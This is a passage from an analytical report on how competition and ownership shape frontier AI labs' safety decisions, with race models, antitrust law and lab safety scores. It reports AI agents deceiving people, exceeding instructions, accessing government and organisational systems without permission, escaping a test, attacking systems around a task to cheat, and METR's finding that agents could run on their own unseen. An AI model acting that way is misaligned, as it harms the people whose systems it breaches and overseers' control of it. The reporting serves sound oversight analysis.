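Both kinds of company had lapses, OpenAI as well as Google and Meta. At the time, xAI had merged with the social network X but did not yet belong to SpaceX. All four companies were trying to take or recover the lead after a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American developers in January 2025. Competition is a more likely cause of the lapses than ownership, though it didn't make them inevitable. Anthropic faced the same rivals but published a system card of about 120 pages on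 the day it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

Anthropic has also had a dispute over timing. Its policy requires it to discuss how a model "significantly more capable" than earlier ones changes the company's risk assessment. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* accuses the company of missing its own deadline for that discussion in 2026. Few outsiders follow this internal policy closely, and customers would hardly have noticed a missed deadline.

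### Why Gemini 3.5 Pro never came out

In late 2025 OpenAI, an independent developer, reacted to competition from Google much as Google had reacted to ChatGPT. It declared its own code red because Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's models and was gaining users quickly, and it released a new model, GPT-5.2, less than two weeks later.

Google then fell behind again. At its developer conference in May 2026, it promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but it missed that date and two others. 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Google changed the model's training data in late June to improve its coding, with disappointing results. Google's structure made the delays worse. DeepMind, Google Cloud, Android and the consumer product teams had overlapping coding projects, and many people had a say in each decision, according to Business Report's *Bureaucracy,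 technology setbacks delay rollout of Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro*. Google never released the model, as Mills's *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (2026) points out.

None of these reports attributes the delay to a safety reviewer, so it isn't evidence of caution. Google was releasing its smaller models quickly in the same period. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) notes that one appeared three weeks after the previous one.

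The delay shows how long a platform company can manage without a leading model. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and had no successor until the end of September. Google's wealth gave it time, and a seven-month gap would have frightened an independent developer's investors far more. But Google's managers still tried to finish sooner, and the pressure on staff was intense. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time because of the need to catch up, and DeepMind's chief executive stepped down from that role in August.

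### Models that companies held back in 2026

Both kinds of company also limited or delayed models because of safety in 2026.

| Model | What the company did | Danger it described | Who made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic, April | Gave access only to selected partners | Finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software | Nobody named |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI, August and September | Paused some work, then released it with limits | Cyberattacks, by people or by the model itself | OpenAI's leadership, under its written procedure |
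| GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI, September | Cancelled the planned October release | Deception and unauthorised actions | Nobody named |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Google, September | Gave access only to vetted cybersecurity experts at first | Misuse by hackers | Nobody named |

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are security flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos* that selling the model to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers ways into every major operating system and browser. He contrasts this with GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it was unsure what people would do with it. Anthropic could name the danger and say what the delay was for. Under the plan that Willison quotes in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, software makers would first use the model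 to repair their products, and Anthropic would test new safeguards on a less dangerous model.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require any of this. According to the system card, the decision "does not stem from" the policy, and readers of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* disagreed about what that meant. One reading is that the policy failed to stop a model too dangerous to sell. More charitably, a commenter said Anthropic had noticed a specific threat and dealt with it, even though the policy is mainly about other dangers. Both can be true. The managers made a careful decision, but they could have made the opposite one without breaking their own rules.

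The restriction also cost Anthropic less than a full delay would have. Partners in its security programme paid $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic then released a public model of the same class, Fable 5, less than three months after announcing Mythos Preview. Fable 5 came with safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic released it then mainly because the safeguards were ready or because it didn't want to forgo so much revenue while OpenAI was catching up.

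OpenAI's written rules had more effect on its decisions. On the night of 6 August, its staff concluded that they could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber abilities, the highest level in the company's safety framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the next day that the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. The framework required such controls during development, before any decision about release. By September the company was sure that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the user's computer.

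OpenAI used the extra weeks to change the model and test the changes. In one test, it gave agents very hard hacking tasks and planted opportunities to cheat by attacking the systems around the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of the disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for the earlier model. OpenAI released Astra in September and limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

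This decision depends mainly on managers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and the board's safety committee oversees the result. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by 18 August, less than two weeks after it first said a model might have reached the top level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Much of the text dated from 2023, so an update was reasonable, but rewriting a rule just as it starts to constrain the company also lets the company make it easier to meet next time.

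GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test of OpenAI's willingness to give something up, since the company expected the model to work much better without human help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that researchers found the model deceived people and went beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after agents accessed government websites without permission.

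Even so, OpenAI had chosen a time when a better model would probably have helped it less than usual. It had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and didn't have enough computing power for its existing customers, so it may not have been able to serve many more. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

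Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. It limited access to cybersecurity experts and gave no date for a public release (Reuters, *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*, 2026). Kavukcuoglu wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach" (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, a large improvement on the six for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and covers outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

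There was some doubt about Google's motives. Mills cites a Bloomberg report that some employees had found Argon's performance lacking, which Google denied, and suggests that the safety debate made a long wait look better. A company with a disappointing model has good reason to describe a limited release as caution. But in October Google also held back Gemini 4 Carbon, which led Artificial Analysis' ranking of models, according to Park (2026), in *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon Tops Benchmarks, But You Can't Use It*. Poor performance is a less plausible explanation for holding back a top-ranked model.

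### Does ownership or competition explain more?

Competitive position predicts these decisions better than ownership does. The main evidence is that the same companies behaved differently when their competitive position changed, even though their owners had not. Google refused to release a chatbot until a competitor threatened its search engine, then rushed one out. Anthropic did not release Claude in 2022 but began selling it soon after ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for months when it had no close competitor, but by 2025 it was giving testers only days to evaluate new models.

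In the autumn of 2026, however, Google was behind and still did not rush Argon to the public, which a simple version of this explanation does not account for. Its two main rivals had already restricted models with similar abilities, which probably helped, because not all of Google's customers could get an unrestricted version elsewhere. The US government was also testing models before release under a voluntary scheme, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what could go wrong. Competition seems to push companies to copy their rivals, which meant less testing in 2025 and more restrictions in 2026. The restrictions are therefore fragile, since one developer could profit by dropping them.

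Ownership still affects how long a company can wait and who can object when it doesn't. Google was able to go seven months without a new flagship, and Microsoft could ignore a joint safety board because it controlled the computers. But no company in the 2026 cases said that a parent's directors or an independent board had overruled its managers. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Google will probably find Google more willing to delay a model it can do without, but in about as much of a hurry to release one it needs.

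## Does gathering researchers in fewer companies slow the race?

If competition pushes developers to cut corners on safety, having fewer developers should reduce that pressure. A platform company that buys laboratories and hires their staff might therefore improve safety somewhat, even if its own oversight is mediocre, because it would have fewer rivals to race against.

Hassabis once hoped to manage the risks of AI by bringing its best developers together in a single team, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, *The Infinity Machine*. Mallaby writes that Hassabis imagined "a band of elite scientists in a secluded research center", rather like the Manhattan Project. A team with no rivals could spend a year studying an alarming result without losing its lead.

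The plan required every gifted researcher and rich backer to accept the same leaders, and it collapsed when Musk helped to found OpenAI after the SpaceX meeting. Mallaby is inclined to think a race was inevitable. The reviewer isn't convinced, since hostile countries have agreed on nuclear treaties. But a weaker claim could still be true, that having fewer developers is safer even when there is more than one.

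### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned this claim into a short mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and only the winner's precautions determine the risk of disaster.

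A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, ability matters much more than risk-taking, so skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that is more than 1.

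With three teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of two-thirds, so the chance of disaster is one-third. If one team cuts its safety by 0.02, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth about two-thirds, so the higher chance of winning adds about 0.0067 to the team's expected payoff. But the team would have won a third of the time anyway, and the extra risk in those cases lowers its expected payoff by the same amount, so it has no reason to cut.

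If a fourth team joins, the gain from cutting safety is still 0.0067, but the loss falls to 0.005 because each team would have won only a quarter of the time anyway. All four therefore cut their precautions until safety reaches one-half. With more rivals, a team is less likely to be the one whose carelessness causes the disaster, so it has less reason to be careful.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when e = 1 and μ = 2:

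| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Merging five teams into two makes everyone much safer in this example, whatever the teams know. Knowing more about capabilities reduces safety because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities and e = 1, the winner's safety level equals its lead, so a team ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

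Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster. If μ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a group of five nearly always includes a strong team that beats them.

### What the model leaves out

The model includes the number of teams but not the number of researchers on each. If half of OpenAI's staff moved to Google, there would still be two teams, and OpenAI might take more risks because it was weaker. A merged team in the model also has no more ability than any other team, whereas a real company that gathered the best researchers might reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

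Real developers release models every few months and respond to each other, rather than running a single race with one finish. A developer can also cause harm without winning, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A company with no rivals might still hurry because it wants revenue or fears a competitor abroad. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Amodei says a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down.

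In newer models of the race, companies can watch each other and react. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he said, "I think so." Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two companies in that position. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point, though never earlier than a monopolist would. If they take too long to find out, they may race until disaster strikes.

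This changes the 2013 lesson about information. Although knowing a rival's strength can make a company reckless, knowing that the rival has really stopped can make it safe to stop too. False information can be worse than accurate information of either kind. *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites earlier work in which a developer that overestimates its rival spends too much on capability. Something like this may have happened with ChatGPT. According to the LessWrong review, OpenAI rushed its release because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot.

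A company that gathers most of the talent could also frighten its rivals into taking more risks, unless they are so far behind that they give up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a simplified AI race chose unsafe development because they were behind.

### How much would fewer developers help?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how the number of developers affects a "takeoff period". This period starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

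| Laboratories | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common speed limit | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to it, so these numbers aren't forecasts. If three racing laboratories instead have a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a common limit lowers it by 21 percentage points rather than 69. The model is more useful for comparing policies. In the 75 percent case, going from three laboratories to two removes 22 percentage points of risk, about a third of what the common limit achieves. By Gan's equations, a single laboratory would go as slowly as three under the limit, so most of the benefit of merging comes from removing the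 last rival.

Two companies might still slow down together without merging. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also models two competing developers, who can keep to a joint pace only if the danger is high enough. The companies' leaders would have to believe the danger was high, which is hard to establish before anything has gone badly wrong.

A rich parent company may help or hurt, depending on how many rivals there are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a critical number of companies, all of them race even though each expects to lose from reaching AGI. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a rival's catastrophe would hurt them anyway, so they may as well try to win. Below the critical number, giving each company more money lowers the risk of catastrophe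 once AGI arrives, because the companies can afford more safety work, but above it, more money raises the risk. The argument that platform companies can pay for caution is therefore strongest when there are few rivals.

### Who may agree to slow down

Competition law makes it easier for one company to slow its own AI development than for two companies to agree to slow theirs. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement needs at least two separate parties. In *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary count as a single party under Section 1.

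Copperweld owned Regal, a steel tubing maker whose former president had started a competing business. Copperweld warned other companies against dealing with him, and a jury found that it had conspired with Regal. The Court rejected the verdict five to three. It reasoned that the two companies had the same interests and compared them to horses pulling a carriage under one driver.

Under this "single-entity" rule, DeepMind and Google Brain could have agreed to slow their research while they were separate laboratories within Google. The rule wouldn't protect the same agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's 13.4 percent stake in Anthropic almost certainly doesn't make those two companies a single entity, since they have different controlling owners and make their own decisions. The rule also doesn't protect a company from claims that it has illegally monopolised a market, and buying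 a major rival to gain the protection could lead to a long dispute with competition regulators.

Amodei knew about this problem when he called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026. In his essay he asked the US government to mediate or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Altman and Amodei both promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to their companies. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Hassabis supported the direction but thought the details needed work.

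Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers across the country. Their complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

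The plaintiffs will probably struggle to prove an agreement, because the four leaders endorsed a general idea in public and none of the accounts describes a schedule, a speed limit or a penalty for breaking one. But the suit could discourage the more specific talks that an effective slowdown would need. Competitors who agree to delay better products are limiting what customers can buy, and a judge may not accept safety as an excuse. Gan notes that the Justice Department weighs the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and safety standards, so an agreement on how to test models would probably carry less legal risk than one on how fast to build them.

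The plaintiffs say they don't object if each company slows down by itself. In Gan's model, when one of three laboratories alone cuts its research to the level of the common limit, the others slow only partly. The chance of catastrophe falls just from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that the common limit achieves.

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. On 29 September the White House and six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on safety controls and audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

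A platform company can legally slow its own laboratories, but it needs a reason to do so. When Google merged its two frontier laboratories in April 2023, it was trying to move faster to catch up with OpenAI.

### Did the acquihires leave fewer racers?

Since 2024, platform companies have gathered researchers mainly by hiring a start-up's leaders and paying for its technology or a share of the business.

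| Date | Start-up | Hired by | Reported payment | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Inflection | Microsoft | About $650 million | Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff |
| June 2024 | Adept | Amazon | About $330 million | David Luan and much of the team |
| August 2024 | Character.AI | Google | $2.7 billion | Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas and some researchers |
| June 2025 | Scale AI | Meta | $14.3 billion, for 49% of the company | Alexandr Wang and a few colleagues |
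| July 2025 | Windsurf | Google | $2.4 billion | Varun Mohan and part of the research team |
| January 2026 | Hume AI | Google | Not disclosed | Alan Cowen and several engineers |

These deals didn't clearly reduce the number of teams in the race. Inflection stopped competing to build frontier models, but Suleyman became head of Microsoft AI, which now builds its own. Luan started a new research laboratory at Amazon, and Wang took charge of Meta's new superintelligence laboratory. Scale AI had mainly sold training data, so Meta used the deal to strengthen its own laboratory rather than remove a competitor. The researchers from the start-ups now had far more money and computing power. If there are already too many companies in the race, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model allows, this makes the race more dangerous.

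An acquihire can also remove a team from its company's governance. Inflection was a public benefit corporation and Microsoft isn't, so the researchers who moved no longer worked under directors with a duty to weigh a public purpose. Britain's competition regulator treated the hiring as a merger and cleared it in September 2024, because it didn't expect a substantial loss of competition. Its job was to protect competition, so it had no reason to ask who would oversee the researchers afterwards.

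### The people who left again

Google's $2.7 billion deal didn't keep Shazeer, who became a co-leader of Gemini and then left for OpenAI in June 2026. In the same week John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis for predicting protein structures, left for Anthropic. Two of his colleagues on that work, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also went to Anthropic, according to Nolan. When Jeff Dean left in August to start Discovery Loop, he took Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le with him, Axios reported.

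A platform company can therefore gather researchers for a while, but it can't count on keeping them. Researchers can easily find another employer, and several competitors can offer them similar computing power. Dean's departure added a company, Discovery Loop, though it hasn't yet shown that it will compete at the frontier.

Frequent moves may also make the race worse by spreading the same methods across companies. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that companies are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are alike. They didn't study hiring, but researchers take a good deal of know-how with them when they leave for a competitor, and their old company loses some of its lead.

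### What resignations can and can't stop

A laboratory that depends on a few hundred people with rare skills has to care about what they will tolerate. If enough of them would leave over a reckless release, managers might hold it back without the board intervening. An engineer told Nolan that Google took the risk of departures seriously enough to offer some staff large bonuses to stay.

But the employees who spoke to Nolan mostly gave other reasons for the departures. They said competitors were offering a lot of money, people were frustrated that Google had fallen behind, and some wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. These reasons give a manager who wants to keep such people an incentive to release better models sooner. The threat of resignations pushes a company only towards what its staff want, and in 2023 most of OpenAI's staff used that threat to bring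 back a chief executive the board had fired.

Some people do leave over safety. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Amodei published his call for a slowdown days later, but there is no evidence that Coxon's resignation prompted it. Turner's resignation from Google didn't change the Pentagon contract, which Google had already signed.

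The economist Albert Hirschman described the harm such departures do in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though customers could switch to lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched first, which left fewer people to complain, and the railways could survive on public money without them. Similarly, a platform company with a large income from search can survive the resignation of a few worried researchers. It loses the people most likely to object, and they lose access to the information that made their objections useful.

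A union could let employees object without leaving. Nolan reports that Google refused to recognise the union at DeepMind voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. The two sides then disagreed about which staff it should cover. A recognised union would protect safety only if its members pressed for it, but their pressure could last longer than the attention a single resignation gets.

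### What a single laboratory would take away

Concentrating researchers in fewer companies makes it harder for them to quit in protest, because they have fewer other places to work. An engineer who objects to Google's military work can currently move to Anthropic and keep building frontier models. If Google employed nearly everyone in the field, an engineer who quit would have to give up frontier work, and Google would have less reason to listen to objections.

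Gathering researchers in fewer companies would also leave outsiders with less to compare. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro looked thin beside Anthropic's far longer report on Claude Opus 4. The Pentagon could tell Anthropic that no other supplier had raised its concerns, but Anthropic's refusal also showed the public that a developer could say no. If there had been only one laboratory, the government would have needed agreement from just that company.

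Competitors also find problems by learning from each other's accidents. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Anthropic might have searched eventually, but OpenAI's disclosure gave it a reason to search then.

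Laboratories could also remove the advantage of getting ahead by sharing their research instead of merging. In Gan's model, laboratories that publish every finding about capabilities immediately slow to the same pace as under a common limit, because none can gain a lead. Real companies would publish late and keep some results back, and developers in other countries could use whatever they published. But sharing research would at least leave several laboratories able to check each other's work, unlike merging them into a single team in a secluded research centre.

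## What can outsiders see and stop at each kind of developer?

Outsiders can compare laboratories as long as several exist, and researchers have scored them. OpenAI and Anthropic score higher than the platform companies, but it is harder to say whether ownership explains the difference. A good score also doesn't mean that outsiders can see more than a company's published policies or stop it from releasing a model.

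### How the two kinds of developer score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The paper, from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how companies manage AI risk, scores each framework from 0 to 100 percent on every criterion and gives more weight to the more important ones. A firm promise earns more than a phrase like "may consider". The scores cover only what a framework says, so a company gets no credit for precautions it takes but leaves out, and loses nothing for promises it might break.

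The median score was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean search company, each got 90 percent for having a board committee that oversees risk. OpenAI's framework lets the board's safety committee reverse a decision by management, and Naver's gives its board or risk committee the final say. Anthropic got 25 percent, because its board received reports on models but its framework named no risk committee. The other nine companies got 10 percent or less. Naver scored only 10 percent overall, so a company can give a committee strong powers even when its safety policy contains very little.

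Microsoft scored highest on independent internal audit, at 50 percent, because its framework falls under the company's ordinary corporate audit. It is unclear from the text whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only check that staff had followed procedure. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored 25 percent each. OpenAI scored zero, as did Amazon and Meta, although defenders of large corporations would expect platform companies to do well on this measure.

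The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their promises. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 2026, using public documents and a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, from testing to whistleblowing, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts could weigh 37 indicators as they liked, but they couldn't check the companies' claims.

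The institute also campaigns on the issues it grades. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement the institute organised to oppose developing superintelligence, and another is whether the company answered the institute's survey.

| Developer | Ownership | Framework, overall | Framework, governance | Board risk committee | Internal audit | Safety Index, overall | Safety Index, governance |
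|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent | 34% | 49% | 25% | 25% | C+ (2.66) | B |
| OpenAI | Independent | 33% | 35% | 90% | 0% | C (2.28) | C |
| Magic | Independent | 11% | 10% | 10% or less | 0% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Cohere | Independent | 8% | 7% | 10% or less | 0% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Mistral | Independent | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | F (0.33) | F |
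| Meta | Platform | 21% | 15% | 10% or less | 0% | D+ (1.32) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Platform | 20% | 12% | 10% or less | 10% | C (2.01) | C− |
| Microsoft | Platform | 18% | 25% | 10% or less | 50% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Amazon | Platform | 18% | 21% | 10% or less | 0% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Platform | 16% | 16% | 10% or less | 10% | F (0.65) | F |

The framework scores describe the policies of 2025, before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and before xAI became part of SpaceX.

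A third project, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. IBM came top with 95 points, and xAI came joint last with 14. IBM is much older than any of the platform companies in the table and doesn't compete at the frontier, so it has less to hide from rivals. Stanford University (2025) concluded that a company's openness depends mainly on how much it chooses to prioritize it, and much less on industry-wide incentives.

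The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but this exaggerates the decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) applied stricter standards to several indicators and scored xAI and three other companies for the first time.

### Why these scores can't isolate ownership

OpenAI and Anthropic have higher framework scores than all five American platform companies. If the seven were ranked at random, those two would take the top two places one time in 21. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but ownership is not the only thing the two have in common. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so the two companies are closer to one independent observation than to two. Both also started with a stated mission to make AI safe, and both published their first frameworks in 2023, before any of the platform companies.

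Cohere and Magic are also independent and scored below all five platform companies. Mistral, a French independent developer, came last in the Safety Index. If independence alone protected safety, these three should have done better. Founders who worry about AI may both set up unusual boards and write detailed safety policies, in which case the boards didn't cause the policies.

A better test would follow one laboratory through a change of owner. DeepMind's sale in 2014 came too early for this, because no developer had a safety framework then. xAI joined SpaceX in early 2026 and fell from fourth place to seventh in the Safety Index between the winter and summer editions. But xAI had also, for the first time, not answered the survey, and the experts criticised it over sexualised images that its chatbot Grok had made of real people, including minors. Elon Musk controlled xAI before and after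 the merger, so even this case is weak evidence of what happens when someone new takes control of a laboratory.

The methods may also be unfair to platform companies. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so Google DeepMind's 12 percent for governance doesn't reflect Alphabet's audit committee or its internal auditors. Still, Google could have stated in its framework who has the power to stop a model. The Safety Index experts looked at more evidence but couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. They also found that OpenAI's leaders can override the internal group that advises them on safety, and that Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases.

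The experts also found that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks, and that Meta had weakened its own. Anthropic and OpenAI had done the same. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put anything durable in its place. Because all four companies loosened the same promise despite their different structures, competition explains the change better than ownership does.

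### What companies study and what they keep back

Outsiders learn about many risks from the companies' published research. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI written between January 2020 and March 2025 at five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them by subject.

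Safety took up about 18 percent of the companies' papers, compared with 13 percent of the universities'. But the companies' researchers concentrated on what happens before release, such as testing models and training them to behave well. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with risks such as misinformation, persuasion, or mistakes in medicine and finance. The universities' share was slightly higher, at 6 percent, and by the end of the period only the universities were paying attention to bias.

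Strauss and colleagues suspect a commercial motive, since a company that documents how its chatbot misleads patients may put off customers and help the people suing it. This motive applies to OpenAI as much as to Google. Most of the findings are for the five companies combined, so they can't show that a platform company studies different risks from an independent developer. University researchers can't easily do the missing research because the companies hold the records of how people use their products. Strauss and colleagues want outsiders to have structured access to those records, and think companies will need some protection from lawsuits before they agree.

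Google DeepMind matters most here, because its papers on generative AI had more citations than those of the top four universities combined. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its review of research and could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Current and former researchers said the company was reluctant to publish work that would help competitors or make Gemini look worse than other models. One said it had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked like retaliation. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers about security flaws.

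A six-month delay makes commercial sense when rivals can copy an idea in weeks. It is harder to defend delaying a finding that Gemini is less safe than another model, since people are using Gemini in the meantime. But OpenAI, which has no parent company, has faced a similar complaint. Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two employees leaving its economic research team.

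### Who may look inside?

Outside evaluators can sometimes see what a company doesn't publish. METR, a non-profit that tests whether frontier models could cause a catastrophe, has had unusually good access to Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. METR (2026) published a review that also covered what Anthropic had removed from the public version.

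METR has used this position to disagree in public. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report discussed the danger of AI automating AI research and relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. The report also relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, and METR noted in an updated review that the company had shared only some of it.

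In November 2026, METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving. On well-specified tasks, progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days after the assessment appeared, Anthropic announced that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed so far.

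Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That worry is reasonable, since any competitor could use a detailed account of how to make AI research twice as fast. But a company can nearly always give this reason for withholding its most alarming evidence, and here the company being assessed decided what the public could read, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. They at least know that something is missing, which they wouldn't if Anthropic had quietly edited the findings.

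METR's freedom to criticise also depends on the companies' goodwill. Stelling and colleagues looked for a promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and all twelve companies scored zero.

Platform companies have also given METR access. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. Microsoft was not included. A large corporation's secrecy and lawyers therefore don't necessarily keep evaluators out. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports the main conclusion that AI agents inside these four companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start running on their own without anyone knowing.

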